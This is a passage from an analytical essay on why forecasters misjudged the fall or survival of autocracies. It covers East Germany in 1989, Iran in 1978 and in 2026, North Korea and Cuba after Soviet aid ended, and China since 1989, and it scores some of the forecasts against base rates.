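*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann 1994), which covers 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles between 1989 and 1991, explains the crowds differently. In its account, each East German knew only a little about how bad the regime was. Marching was risky, so others could infer from a large turnout that many people had had bad experiences of their own. People judged turnout against what they had expected, and ordinary citizens were more persuasive than known dissidents, who would have marched anyway. Once the marches had made the regime's failings public, its position became untenable.

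The two accounts are compatible, but only Lohmann's predicts that crowds will shrink once they have nothing new to reveal. The Monday marches did die out slowly even though marching had become safe, which Kuran's thresholds don't explain. But crowds also shrink when people have got what they wanted, so the decline only modestly supports Lohmann's account.

Lohmann also gives a mathematical example in which ten people can bring down a regime if at least three of them revolt. Success is worth 1 to each person, and each has a private cost of taking part between 0 and 1. A person joins if the chance that their participation will be decisive exceeds their cost. Three patterns of behaviour are then self-consistent. In the first, nobody joins and the regime survives. In the second, only people with costs below about 0.036 join, and the regime's chance of falling is about half of one per cent. In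 the third, everyone with a cost below about 0.282 joins, and the chance is 57 per cent. The three cases differ only in what people expect of one another.

Scholars dispute whether real protesters reasoned in this way. Opp and colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990 and found that many thought their own participation had made a difference. The researchers interpreted this belief as a helpful illusion. Lohmann objected that people may have judged their influence correctly, and that respondents who already knew the revolution had succeeded could not reliably report their earlier beliefs. Opp replied that surveys reveal more about protesters' attitudes than a formal model without data. Lohmann's objection about hindsight is hard to answer because nobody had asked the same people these questions in September 1989.

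### Could anyone have predicted the date?

Kuran concludes that revolutions will continue to surprise the world. Predicting one would require knowing everyone's threshold, which people hide from neighbours, pollsters and the police. Governments add to the difficulty by keeping their own surveys secret. *Now out of Never* mentions a Czechoslovak public opinion bulletin that carried a reminder in every issue that researchers should not show it even to friends.

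The Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig did collect some good data. It gave young East Germans written questionnaires in groups, so that nobody could trace an answer to a person. The share of apprentices who identified strongly with their country fell from about half in 1985 to under a fifth by late 1988. An analyst with these figures would have known that support was falling, but could not have told from them whether the regime would collapse in 1989 or 1995.

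Part of the unpredictability comes from the way the model is built. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the sociologist Mark Granovetter's example of a group of 100 that works like the ten above, but let people occasionally join too early or drop out by mistake. A little of this randomness removed most of the unpredictability, because someone usually filled the gap left by the missing person, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. How strongly people wanted change became a better guide to whether they would act. Given time, a chance protest could also start a cascade in a group with too few natural instigators. These results weaken the claim that one person's courage decides whether a country revolts, but the date of a revolt remains as uncertain as before.

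Kuran (1995) defended his position in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, part of a symposium on prediction in the *American Journal of Sociology*. Randall Collins, whose forecast of the Soviet break-up had by then largely come true, replied that scholars can make predictions by combining a sound theory with facts about a state's starting position, though he claimed accuracy only to within decades. Charles Tilly doubted that revolutions follow any single general model and thought scholars should study the smaller causal processes that recur in different combinations from case to case.

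Kuran and Collins were mostly answering different questions. Collins could say that a state was at serious risk without contradicting Kuran, who argued that nobody could predict the month of its collapse. Kuran's theory can also be fairly criticized because nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, so it can explain any outcome afterward, whether the protest grows or fizzles.

A forecaster at the start of 1989 could still have done better than Honecker. Anyone who believed that Gorbachev would not send tanks should have raised their estimate of the regime's annual chance of collapse from the rate for Europe's communist governments, at most about 0.8 per cent, to the average for all autocracies, 4.9 per cent. Even then, the regime would have seemed far more likely than not to survive the year. By late September, when Poland had a non-communist prime minister and the Hungarian border was open,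 the estimate should have been several times higher again.

### Why the files did not save the regime

Surveillance protects a regime mainly at the start of a cascade, when the police can find the few people willing to protest before others do and jail, exile or frighten them. It also raises the punishment that everyone else expects, which in Kuran's terms raises *p*. This worked in East Germany for decades after 1953. But it depended on people believing that the state would act on what it knew, and on 9 October 70,000 people saw that it would not. By 6 November the crowd in Leipzig alone outnumbered all the Stasi's staff and informers nationwide.

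The authorities had enough weapons in Leipzig for a massacre, but no senior official was willing to order one without Soviet backing. Jäger's superiors in Berlin were no more decisive a month later. Modern surveillance might have stopped more people earlier, when the crowd was still 1,200, but on 9 October it could only have identified the marchers for Hackenberg.

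## Iran: the missed revolution of 1979 and the predicted collapse of 2026

In 1978 American analysts expected the Shah of Iran to crush the protests against him by force. He never fully did, and an Islamic Republic replaced his monarchy in February 1979. In January 2026 the republic's leaders ordered a massacre of protesters. Seven weeks later American and Israeli bombs killed the supreme leader, and traders on Polymarket thought the regime more likely than not to fall, but it was still in power in early December.

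### What Washington expected in 1978

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi had been on the throne since 1941 and could count on oil revenue, a large army, a feared secret police and American support. Two years before he fled, State Department analysts forecast "relatively clear sailing until at least the mid-1980s". *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution* (Byrne 2019) notes that they also thought he was in fine health. In fact he had lymphatic cancer, which killed him in July 1980.

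Protests spread from January 1978. Shia Muslims mourn again on the fortieth day after a death, so shootings of protesters tended to lead to new demonstrations forty days later. In August the CIA judged that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even 'prerevolutionary' situation". In September the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the Shah likely "to remain actively in power over the next ten years". Kevjn Lim, in *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*, quotes both assessments from a House of Representatives staff report of January 1979. Major Don Adamick of the DIA did warn of further religious demonstrations that summer, but said the government "will probably be able to handle the situation".

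The agencies also began a joint estimate. In the draft of 6 September, they wrote that the government had "the ability to use as much force as it needs to control violence" and that the risk of the riots getting out of control was relatively small. Two days later soldiers killed dozens of demonstrators in Tehran's Jaleh Square, and the Shah imposed martial law. Officials in Washington then read in their daily intelligence digests that he seemed to have recovered his self-confidence, according to CIE's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence, November 1978*. Later that month State Department staff wrote that he "no longer appears to be in immediate danger of being overthrown", though they doubted he could survive the next 18 to 24 months.

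Strikes in the oilfields and riots in Tehran ended the optimism. The Shah appointed a military government on 6 November, and three days later the CIA conceded that he had substantially reduced his chances of saving the dynasty. He left Iran in January.

The DIA's ten-year forecast would have been reasonable in a quiet year, since the base rate for monarchies implied an 82 per cent chance that the Shah's regime would last the decade. But by September 1978 Iran had seen eight months of growing unrest and was under martial law, and the DIA's analysts were still forecasting as if it were an ordinary monarchy.

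A few people did better. Henry Precht, who ran the State Department's Iran desk, gave British diplomats a gloomy forecast in October, but both they and his own superiors thought he was badly mistaken. Byrne argues that embassy staff had also described the religious opposition in some detail, but often sent their reports through slow, low-priority channels, and senior officials rarely read them. Those officials also had little interest in such reports. UPI's *Pointing the Finger* (1979) quotes an intelligence analyst who told the House panel that until recently "you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran".

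### Beliefs that no event could disprove

The CIA commissioned a post-mortem of its own performance, written mainly by the political scientist Robert Jervis, with John Devlin. *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, Mid-1977–7 November 1978* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979) traced the analysts' expectation that the regime would survive largely to their existing beliefs that the opposition would split and that the Shah would use force if matters became serious. It found that the analysts had not ignored any large body of evidence.

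Almost nothing short of the regime's collapse could count against either belief. A united opposition might still split, and the Shah might still crush the next demonstration after holding back from the last. Analysts even found his restraint reassuring, reasoning that he would have acted if the danger were real. So unrest could grow very large without anyone re-examining the forecast.

The two beliefs also conflicted. Repression would probably unite the opposition, and the longer the Shah waited for a split, the more force he would need. There were signs that he would not order a crackdown. He had vacillated all year, Washington was urging restraint, and visitors found him depressed and uncertain. Yet the CIA's analysts wrote no paper on whether he would crack down, and none mainly about whether the regime could be overthrown. They wrote mostly short items about the latest events, and the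 contrary evidence arrived in small pieces over months. Jervis and Devlin recommended that analysts make sharp, explicit predictions so that they would notice when events turned out differently.

The analysts also knew very little about the opposition. American officials had few direct contacts with it until the autumn of 1978, partly because the Shah had asked Washington to avoid them. The CIA's analytical centre had four full-time Iran specialists. They did not know how large a network Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini had built from exile, what he was saying on the cassettes that circulated in Iran, or how many people heard them. Much of his attack was on an economic programme that favoured the rich and on the Shah, whom many Iranians saw as an agent of foreigners, but the analysts thought he appealed mainly to people who feared modernisation would weaken Islam.

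The analysts correctly judged the army loyal, but the regime's weak point was the Shah, who had to give the orders. Soldiers remained willing to carry them out until very late in the year, and began to waver only when he seemed about to give up.

Jervis and Devlin were cautious about crediting the people who had taken the unrest seriously, because most of them had long thought the Shah weak. They suspected that a check of these people's earlier predictions would show that they had wrongly expected him to fall several times before. They added that intelligence agencies hold post-mortems on dangers they failed to foresee but hardly ever on false alarms, so nobody knew whether analysts were generally too complacent.

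### Did the revolutionaries know?

Better contacts might not have been enough to predict the revolution. In *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004), the sociologist Charles Kurzman examines economic, cultural, organisational, political and military explanations of the revolution and concludes that none would have allowed an observer to predict it. His main reason is that the participants did not know what would happen either. Iranians spent 1978 asking one another whether they would march or strike, and many joined only when they came to think the movement could win.

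Kurzman's account is close to the threshold model of protest that Kuran applied to East Germany. In Kuran's model, however, citizens hide opinions they already hold, so a perfect secret poll could in principle show how near they are to revolt. In Kurzman's account, Iranians were changing their minds from week to week, so a poll in the spring would have given an analyst little information about the autumn.

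Jervis and Kurzman disagree about how much an intelligence service could have learned, but both positions are compatible with the same forecast. Nobody could have predicted that the regime would fall in February 1979, but an analyst who asked in September 1978 what would happen if the Shah did not crack down could have given collapse a substantial probability. The State Department staff came close to doing this when they doubted that he would last the next two years.

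American officials then made the opposite mistake. For months after Khomeini took power, according to Byrne, they tended to think they could come to terms with the new regime or that it would soon collapse. Nima Mina (2026) points out in *Survival Is Not Strength* that analysts have for decades read each crisis as a sign that the system was nearing exhaustion, and that the regime has outlived every such prediction. A regime with the average yearly risk of 4.9 per cent would have had only about a 9 per cent chance of reaching its forty-seventh year, so the Islamic Republic is probably one of the more durable regimes.

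### The uprising of January 2026

The crisis of 2026 was economic at first. The rial fell to about 1.5 million to the dollar, official inflation reached 42 per cent in December 2025, and food prices rose by 72 per cent. Merchants in Tehran's Grand Bazaar began protesting over prices on 28 December. Students joined them, and the protesters were soon demanding the end of the Islamic Republic. After Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, called for united protests, crowds filled Tehran on 8 January. An unnamed European diplomat, citing intelligence, estimated the national turnout on 9 January at five million, about one Iranian in eighteen.

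On 9 January the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, ordered the security council to crush the protests "by any means necessary", according to The New York Times. Members of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that Khomeini created to protect the revolution, and of the Basij, their volunteer militia, did most of the killing on 8 and 9 January. By the middle of the month they had largely cleared the streets. The estimates of how many people died are very far apart:

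| Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117, including security forces |
| HRANA, a US-based human rights news agency | 7,007 confirmed by late February, another 11,744 cases under review |
| UN special rapporteur on human rights in Iran | Possibly more than 20,000 civilians |
| Amir Parasta, a German-Iranian surgeon, to *Time* | 30,304 in hospital records for 8 and 9 January |
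| Iran International, an opposition broadcaster | About 36,500 |
| International Centre for Human Rights | At least 43,000 |

HRANA's figure is the best minimum, because HRANA published a list of names. The highest figures are harder to check. Al Jazeera objected that Iran International had not published the official reports it relied on, and the hospital count comes from one doctor's network. Even the government's number is higher than any estimate for the crackdowns of 2019 (300 to 1,500 deaths) or 2022 and 2023 (about 550 deaths).

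Students began a second wave of protests on 21 February. A week later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing Khamenei on the first day. The war also killed security council secretary Ali Larijani and the commanders of the Guards and the Basij. On 8 March the government named Khamenei's son Mojtaba supreme leader.

### What traders and commentators predicted

On 28 February, the first day of the bombing, a Polymarket contract on the regime's collapse by the end of 2027 stood at 55 per cent, according to Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026). By 8 June it had fallen to 13 per cent. These percentages are prices, although Arab News describes them as shares of gamblers. At 55 per cent, a contract that pays a dollar if the regime falls costs 55 cents. Traders also priced the regime's survival of the attack at 59 per cent on 28 February and 99 per cent in June, apparently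 on a contract that ran to the end of June.

Together, these prices imply that in February traders saw a 41 per cent chance of collapse by the end of June and a further 14 per cent chance over the following year and a half. If the regime survived June, the remaining risk would then be 14 in 59, or about 24 per cent. In June traders put it at only 13 per cent. Much of the drop since February therefore reflected the regime's survival through the months they had thought most dangerous, and the rest came from traders revising their view.

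The 41 per cent forecast had a Brier score of 0.17. A forecast at the base rate for four months, a little over 1 per cent, would have scored almost zero. One case does not prove the traders were foolish, and a government under attack by two air forces faces more danger than an average one. But the traders had reasons for caution, because the Egyptian regime had survived Sadat's assassination and the Guards had shown seven weeks earlier that they would shoot.

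If Arab News has the date right, the longer contract is still open, and its June price was about twice the base rate for the time remaining. If the contract ran only to the end of 2026, as "before 2027" would mean, the price was about six times the base rate. Either way, the traders moved their estimate in the right direction. A later contract, on the regime falling by 30 September, traded at 2 per cent over the summer.

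Officials and commentators mostly made claims that can't be scored. Ynet's *Trump promised 'regime change'* (2026) contrasted the president's promise with the situation in late August, when hard-line generals and clerics were consolidating power. The Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026) warned the same month that time was not on the leaders' side, but gave no date. By contrast, the scholars Narges Bajoghli and Vali Nasr wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in June that the war had produced a new and confident Iran. Mina accepts that the regime is resilient but doubts that it is stronger, because it depends more and more on coercion. The distinction is sensible, though regimes that depend on coercion can last a long time.

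The crisis continued in early December. President Masoud Pezeshkian had held up a memorandum ending the American war in June, but the Strait of Hormuz was closed and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. A third wave of protests had begun on 17 November, and The National's *'Twenty cities, one voice'* (2026) reported a nationwide strike by lorry drivers ten days later.

### Why the regime held

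The clearest difference from 1978 is that Khamenei ordered his forces to shoot and they did. The Shah's army would probably have fired for longer than he asked it to. Analysts had some reason to expect the Shah to use force, since his troops had put down an uprising in 1963, but by the autumn of 1978 he had been hesitating for months. The evidence that Khamenei would use force was much more recent, since his forces had crushed protests in 2019 and 2022. A former Interior Ministry official told Iran International that preparations for a massacre had begun in 2022 and included choosing high positions for snipers. Some police officers and soldiers went over to the protesters, but too few to stop the shooting.

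The leadership also stayed together. Pezeshkian spoke of a right to peaceful protest and apologised to the nation in February, but he did not control the security forces and did not break with the men who did. Khamenei's death might have set off a struggle for power, but the regime named a successor within eight days.

The protesters had nobody comparable to Khomeini. Pahlavi could bring out large crowds, but he did so from abroad. The other opponents included the exiled Mojahedin-e-Khalq, republicans, trade unionists, and Kurdish, Baloch and Arab parties seeking autonomy or independence. The opposition in 2026 was divided, as American analysts had wrongly counted on it being in 1978. Once the bombing started, Pahlavi urged people to stay indoors and chant from the rooftops.

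It is hard to say how much each of these factors mattered. If the Guards had refused to fire, a divided opposition might have been strong enough, as it was in Leipzig, where nobody led the crowd.

### Cameras and blackouts

Iran had spent several years building systems to watch its citizens, mainly to enforce the law that women cover their hair. Nationwide protests followed the death in September 2022 of Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old whom the morality police had arrested over her headscarf. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras in public places to identify unveiled women and send them warnings by text message. UN investigators reported in March 2025 that the authorities had also installed facial recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university, and ran an app called Nazer that lets approved users report the number plate of a car carrying an unveiled woman. The owner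 receives a text message, and the police can impound the car.

Cameras suit enforcement of the headscarf law because the offence is visible and the police can punish it days later, one person at a time. Even so, many women in Tehran now go out with their hair uncovered. A crowd of a million is much harder to control, because software can identify some of the people in it but cannot disperse them. The authorities arrested more than 53,000 people during the protests. Cameras may have helped them find some, but no public figures show how many arrests came from cameras rather than from informers and plain-clothes agents.

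The government cut off internet and telephone services as the protests grew, to stop people from organising. The largest reported turnout came on 9 January, when the blackout was already in force, so it did not keep people at home. It made the killing harder to report, which is one reason why the death tolls differ so widely. It may have discouraged protesters by hiding how many others were marching, or emboldened them by hiding how many were dying. The crowds left the streets after two days of gunfire, and it is unclear how much the blackout contributed.

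### Have the Guards replaced the clerics?

Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since the strike that killed his father and wounded him. He communicates in writing or through deputies. In August he chose Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guards in the 1980s, to run the security council. In *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, Perry (2026) cites former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures who say the Guards may now dominate key decisions. In *Iran's next opposition will come from inside its shrinking regime*, Sultan Al Nuaimi (2026) argues that the Guards are redefining who belongs to the inner circle.

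Geddes and colleagues also count a change of rules from within as the end of a regime. If commanders now make the decisions that clerics used to make, and Mojtaba Khamenei only signs them, a coder could argue that the 1979 regime has ended.

The case against calling this a collapse is stronger for now. The Guards have belonged to the ruling elite since the revolution, so they are hardly a different group. The supreme leader is still a cleric, and he is his predecessor's son. Hamidreza Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, also sees the new leader as the one consolidating power, by promoting hardliners close to him, with Rezaei as his representative on war and peace. That looks like a change of leader followed by a reshuffle. It would be much better evidence of a collapse if a Guards commander took the top post, or if the Guards chose the next supreme leader over the clergy's objections.

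The answer would turn the scores around. Suppose scholars eventually date a collapse to August 2026:

| Forecast of collapse by the end of 2027 | Score if the regime survives | Score if it ended in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, the base rate for 22 months | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| 13%, Polymarket on 8 June | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 55%, Polymarket on 28 February | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The February traders would then have made the best of the three forecasts, though few of them can have had this event in mind. They would probably not be paid, because hardly any newspaper would announce the fall of the Islamic Republic while a Khamenei was still its supreme leader. Orrery's *Will the Iranian regime fall by September 30?* lists a consensus of credible reporting as the test for settling that contract.

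## North Korea and Cuba after Soviet aid ended

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, North Korea and Cuba lost the cheap oil, subsidised trade and credit that had kept their economies going. Both economies collapsed, as many analysts had expected, but neither government fell. The analysts had expected both regimes to fall within a few years because economic collapse seemed to have brought down the governments of Eastern Europe.

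Nicholas Eberstadt, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, published "The Coming Collapse of North Korea" in June 1990, before Soviet aid had stopped. As the historian Bruce Cumings notes in *The Last Hermit*, Eberstadt had made his name by documenting the decline in Soviet life expectancy years before the Soviet collapse, so he had some reason to take signs of decay seriously.

### How bad the slumps were

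North Korea publishes few economic statistics, so economists reconstruct its trade from its partners' records. In a 2004 article for the Hoover Institution, Eberstadt used these records to show that the country's imports fell from nearly $3 billion in 1990 to under $1.2 billion in 1998. The Japan Times' *Rethinking joint strategy on North Korea* (1999) gives an estimate that the economy shrank by more than half between 1992 and 1996. South Korea's central bank estimated that it shrank by closer to a third over the 1990s.

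Famine followed and was at its worst from about 1995 to 1998. In *Life Inside North Korea* (2003), the economist Marcus Noland told a Senate subcommittee that it had killed perhaps 600,000 to one million people, roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the population. Some aid groups put the toll at three million or more by extrapolating from interviews with refugees, many of whom came from the hard-hit north-east. The demographers Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek later used the country's censuses to estimate 240,000 to 420,000 deaths.

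Cuba's output fell by about 35 per cent between 1989 and 1993. By comparison, the American economy shrank by a little over a quarter in the Great Depression. Cuba's imports fell by about three-quarters, and some 50,000 Cubans developed nerve damage associated with poor diet, but there was no famine.

### The forecasts

When Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder, died in July 1994, some commentators gave the regime six months and others three years at most. South Korea's president compared the North to a broken aeroplane heading for a crash landing. *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (Byman and Lind, 2010) collects similar statements by officials. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in Korea, said in 1997 that the North would "disintegrate". In *Hastening Korean Reunification* (1997), Eberstadt expected it to implode soon.

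The Miami Herald reporter Andrés Oppenheimer titled his 1992 book on Cuba *Castro's Final Hour*. In August 1993, American intelligence agencies judged that Fidel Castro's government had a better than even chance of falling within the next few years. Their estimate is easier to score than Oppenheimer's title because it included a probability and a rough deadline.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
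|---|---|---|---|
| Eberstadt | June 1990 | North Korea will collapse | Still in power |
| Oppenheimer | 1992 | Castro is in his final hour | Castro ruled until 2006 |
| US intelligence agencies | August 1993 | Castro's government will probably fall within a few years | False alarm |
| Eberstadt | 1995 | Kim Jong Il's reign will be neither stable nor long | He ruled for 17 years |
| Eberstadt | March 1997 | North Korea will soon implode | False alarm |
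| Noland | July 1997 | North Korea will muddle through | Correct so far |
| CIA panel | Late 1997 | Most doubt the status quo can last five years | False alarm |

The CIA panel's 1997 forecast was milder than Byman and Lind's description of it as a prediction of collapse within five years. The CIA's *Exploring the Implications of Alternative North Korean Endgames* (1998) records that most of the former officials, academics and officers on the panel doubted the status quo could last more than five years, with estimates ranging from two years to ten. Its introduction says the discussion was not meant as a prediction. The panellists saw no significant threat to Kim Jong Il's control, and some calculated that he needed only about $300 million a year in extra hard currency to cover food and other essentials. They also knew that China did not want the North to collapse and that South Korea dreaded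 the cost of reunification. They identified most of the reasons the regime would survive but gave them too little weight.

If the panel's majority view amounted to a 60 per cent chance of collapse by the end of 2002, its Brier score is 0.36. The average rate of collapse since 1946 implied a 22 per cent chance over five years, which gives a better score of 0.05.

The declassified papers that Wampler (2006) collected in *North Korea's Collapse?* show that government analysts were more careful at the time. In an April 1996 memorandum for President Clinton, the State Department judged that the regime faced no serious near-term threat to its survival. That December, the department's intelligence bureau found that the food shortage was causing no serious political problems. But Byman and Lind repeat a report that Clinton officials agreed in 1994 to provide North Korea with nuclear reactors partly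 because they expected the regime to collapse before the United States had to deliver them.

Noland answered Eberstadt's 1997 article four months later in *Foreign Affairs* with "Why North Korea Will Muddle Through". He later explained in *Avoiding the Apocalypse* (Noland 2000) that muddling through meant making piecemeal reforms, with foreign support, that kept the regime in power but stopped short of fundamental change. This fairly describes the next quarter of a century, but predictions of collapse continued. RealClearWorld's *Doomsday* (2015) carried a forecast by a former National Security Council official, who had planned for a North Korean collapse in the 1990s, that the country would be gone within a decade. It still existed when that deadline passed in June 2025.

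### Eberstadt's second thoughts

In the 2004 article, Eberstadt admitted that his guesses had been "somewhat off the mark". He suggested that North Korea might have come very close to collapse without outsiders knowing, and compared it with the Ottoman Empire during the Allied naval attack on the Dardanelles in March 1915. The Allied fleet turned back after mines sank three ships. Its commander did not know that the Ottoman gunners had nearly run out of shells and that officials were preparing to flee Constantinople. Eberstadt conceded that nobody can tell whether North Korea had a similar escape until its archives open. He may be right, but anyone who predicted a collapse that didn't happen could make the same defence.

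He also argued that foreign aid had rescued the regime, but aid explains the regime's recovery better than its survival, because most of the new money arrived after the worst years. Excluding trade with China, North Korea's imports exceeded its exports by about $50 million in 1997 and by more than $900 million in 2002, as South Korea pursued its "sunshine policy" of reconciliation. The United States, the North's main enemy, gave more than $1 billion in food, fuel oil and medical supplies between 1996 and 2002. But imports were at their lowest in 1998, and by Eberstadt's own account the famine eased about a year later.

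Eberstadt added that in his 1999 book he had meant only economic collapse, a breakdown of the system in which people exchange their labour for food. That defence doesn't cover his 1995 remark about Kim Jong Il's reign, which was a political forecast.

### How Pyongyang decided who went hungry

Byman and Lind attribute the North Korean regime's survival to six tools. They argue that it prevents a popular revolt through restrictive social policies, control of information and the use of force, and prevents a coup by giving favours to the elite, extracting money from foreign governments and maintaining rival security agencies.

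Kim Jong Il needed the loyalty of only a small group, somewhere between 200 and 5,000 generals, Party officials and bureaucrats. The state sorts everyone else by family background into "core", "wavering" and "hostile" classes, which determine where people live and what they eat. During the famine, residents of Pyongyang, most of them from the core class, sometimes received double the rations of people in the provinces. Researchers and aid workers think hunger was worst in about 35 rural counties that the government closed to the World Food Programme, and where it may have held exiles and run prison camps. Total output was therefore a poor guide to whether Kim could still pay the people whose loyalty he needed.

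North Korea's police made it very hard for people to organise. Every family belongs to a neighbourhood group of thirty to fifty households under an official who reports on them, and the authorities may imprison the relatives of anyone they judge disloyal. Two people who trust each other might talk politics, but not in front of a third. North Koreans therefore had almost no way of learning how many others shared their views, which matters in Kuran's theory of revolutions. Byman and Lind cite the historian Andrei Lankov's observation that the country's starving farmers died without rebelling.

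The army was the more serious danger. Several security agencies report to the leader separately, so that each can inform on the others. A Guard Command of about 50,000 men, with its own tanks and aircraft, protects him from the regular army. A separate corps of about 70,000 defends the capital.

Byman and Lind accept that strong regimes may be better able to use such tools, in which case the tools are partly a sign of strength rather than its cause. A more awkward problem is that their supporting examples from the Middle East and North Africa included Egypt and Tunisia, whose rulers fell to uprisings within a year of publication. A list of the tools a regime uses therefore can't by itself identify which regimes will last.

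The controls also weakened without bringing the regime down. After the famine, hungry border guards took bribes, and smugglers brought in video recorders and South Korean dramas. North Korean propaganda stopped denying that the South was richer and instead described the South as depraved.

### Cuba's years without a patron

China kept supplying North Korea throughout the 1990s, but Cuba had no comparable patron until October 2000, when Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, agreed to provide 53,000 barrels of oil a day on easy terms. The amount later rose to about 100,000 barrels a day, and Cuba paid largely with the work of its doctors. Cuba's slump had bottomed out seven years before the agreement, so Venezuelan oil was not the reason Castro survived it.

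Fidel Castro stayed in power partly by loosening state control of the economy. His government legalized holding dollars in 1993, which brought in money from relatives abroad, and opened farmers' markets the next year. It also courted foreign tourists, often through companies run by the army, which gave senior officers a stake in the reforms.

Emigration was the other outlet for discontent. On 5 August 1994 several thousand people rioted on Havana's seafront. Castro then told his forces to let people leave, and within weeks more than 30,000 set out for Florida on rafts and small boats. In September the United States agreed to admit at least 20,000 Cubans a year, and Cuba closed the coast again.

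The East German exodus had helped to start a revolt, but Castro, unlike Honecker, controlled when people could leave. North Korea instead tried to keep people in. Persuasion's *Why North Korea Survives* notes that few autocracies restrict emigration so severely, and that the authorities also run campaigns to discredit defectors and deter them from political activity abroad. Both policies worked, so an analyst can't treat open or closed borders as a sign of weakness without knowing who controls them.

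### Four handovers of power

Dictators' deaths in office rarely end their regimes, but forecasters expected the founders' deaths to bring down both regimes, which the slump had already weakened. Kim Il Sung had spent fourteen years preparing his son Kim Jong Il to succeed him, and the elite accepted the transfer in 1994 during an economic collapse.

Byman and Lind were more worried about the next succession. In 2010 Kim Jong Il had no declared heir, and they warned that his sudden death could divide the elite and make collapse possible. He presented his son Kim Jong Un to the public that September and died in December 2011. The son had only about fifteen months of public preparation, but the regime survived. In 2013 Kim Jong Un had his uncle Jang Song-thaek executed, whom Byman and Lind had listed among Kim Jong Il's trusted relatives.

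When Fidel Castro fell ill in July 2006, he handed power to his brother Raúl. Raúl had commanded the armed forces since 1959, so officers were used to obeying him. Miguel Díaz-Canel, a Party official from outside the family, became president in 2018 and Party leader in 2021. All four handovers changed the leader but not the regime.

### Where the two regimes stand in late 2026

Kim Jong Un looks secure. He has nuclear weapons, and Russia, which bought his shells and soldiers for its war in Ukraine, has joined China as a patron. Chung (2026) reports in *Kim Jong Un demands ideological control to guard youth against ‘impure ideas’* that Kim sent a letter in November to a conference of local Party secretaries, ordering them to tighten ideological control over young people. American officials once planned for the collapse of his father's regime, but the American president has now repeatedly asked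 Kim in public for a meeting, as Zwirko (2026) reports in *Kim Jong Un slams ‘enemy’ naval activities amid Trump’s calls to meet*.

Cuba is in much worse condition. Its official population fell from about 11.1 million at the end of 2021 to 9.7 million three years later, mostly because of emigration. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and President Trump said that no more Venezuelan oil or money would go to Cuba. Cuba's state electricity company forecast a shortfall of 1,680 megawatts for the evening peak on 5 December, about half of normal demand in recent years.

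Even so, Díaz-Canel was still receiving foreign visitors as president and Party leader in early December, according to Cubadebate's *Recibió Díaz-Canel delegación de congresistas colombianos* (2026). That week he also accused unnamed opponents of a "flagrant violation" of Cuban airspace, according to a headline in Cubadebate's *Dialogó Díaz-Canel con amigos de Cuba y profesionales de la salud* (2026). Cubadebate is a state outlet, so it is reliable on who holds office but not on unrest.

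### When losing a patron brings a regime down

The forecasters of the 1990s were right that losing Soviet support was dangerous. About twelve governments outside Europe depended heavily on it in the late 1980s, and four of them had lost power by the end of 1993. Rebels overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Ethiopia, voters removed Nicaragua's, and South Yemen merged with North Yemen. The other eight, in Angola, Cambodia, Cuba, Laos, Mongolia, Mozambique, North Korea and Vietnam, were still in power, though Mongolian voters removed theirs in 1996. Four in twelve is 33 per cent in four years, compared with the 18 per cent that the average collapse rate implies, though another analyst might choose a slightly different list.

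All four regimes could lose power without a revolt by hungry citizens. Afghanistan and Ethiopia already had armed rebels, Nicaragua's rulers had agreed to a contested election, and South Yemen's leaders negotiated a merger with North Yemen. North Korea and Cuba had no armed rebels and held no contested elections, and the Kims had good reason to fear a merger with South Korea, which was far richer and had twice as many people. Both regimes also grew out of guerrilla struggles, which tend to produce loyal officers.

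An economic collapse on this scale reliably led to emigration, black markets, corrupt officials and a search for new money abroad. It made the regime more likely to fall, but the chance stayed below 50 per cent. For Cuba, which has now lost a second patron, a reasonable estimate of the chance of collapse over four years is 18 to 33 per cent. The blackouts alone don't justify a higher estimate. When Cubans protested over shortages and power cuts in dozens of towns in July 2021, the police cleared the streets within days.

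## China: predictions of collapse, democracy and durability since 1989

In June 1989 Chinese soldiers killed hundreds, possibly thousands, of people as they cleared pro-democracy protesters from the centre of Beijing. By the end of 1991 communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe and in Moscow, and many Western specialists thought the Chinese Communist Party would be next. It is still in power 37 years after the killings. Since 1989 some forecasters have kept predicting its collapse, others have predicted that economic growth would make China democratic, and a smaller group has argued that the Party would last.

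### Forecasts of collapse

The earliest forecasts relied mostly on an analogy with Eastern Europe. NBR's *Realism or Evangelism?* describes a seminar near Boston in October 1990 where a well-known China expert argued that the peasants were as devoted to freedom as the Tiananmen students and would soon rise up to win it.

Jack Goldstone, an American sociologist, argued in "The Coming Chinese Collapse" (*Foreign Policy*, 1995) that China would face a terminal crisis within ten to fifteen years. His general theory is that states break down when they run short of money while their elites are divided and a growing population has reason to revolt, and he saw all three conditions in China. His fiscal evidence was good, since government revenue had fallen from about 31 per cent of national output in 1978 to about 10 per cent in 1995. But the central government had rewritten the tax system in 1994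 to recover its share, and by 2010 revenue had risen to about 20 per cent.

Pessimism about China grew again in the late 1990s. American Diplomacy's *Is China Unstable* (1999) reports that *The Economist* speculated about the country's break-up in its last issue of 1998, and that President Clinton warned of the dangers of an unstable China in April 1999. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of China's Collapse Is Greatly Exaggerated*, fear of a collapse had also become one of the unspoken reasons for Washington's policy of engagement.

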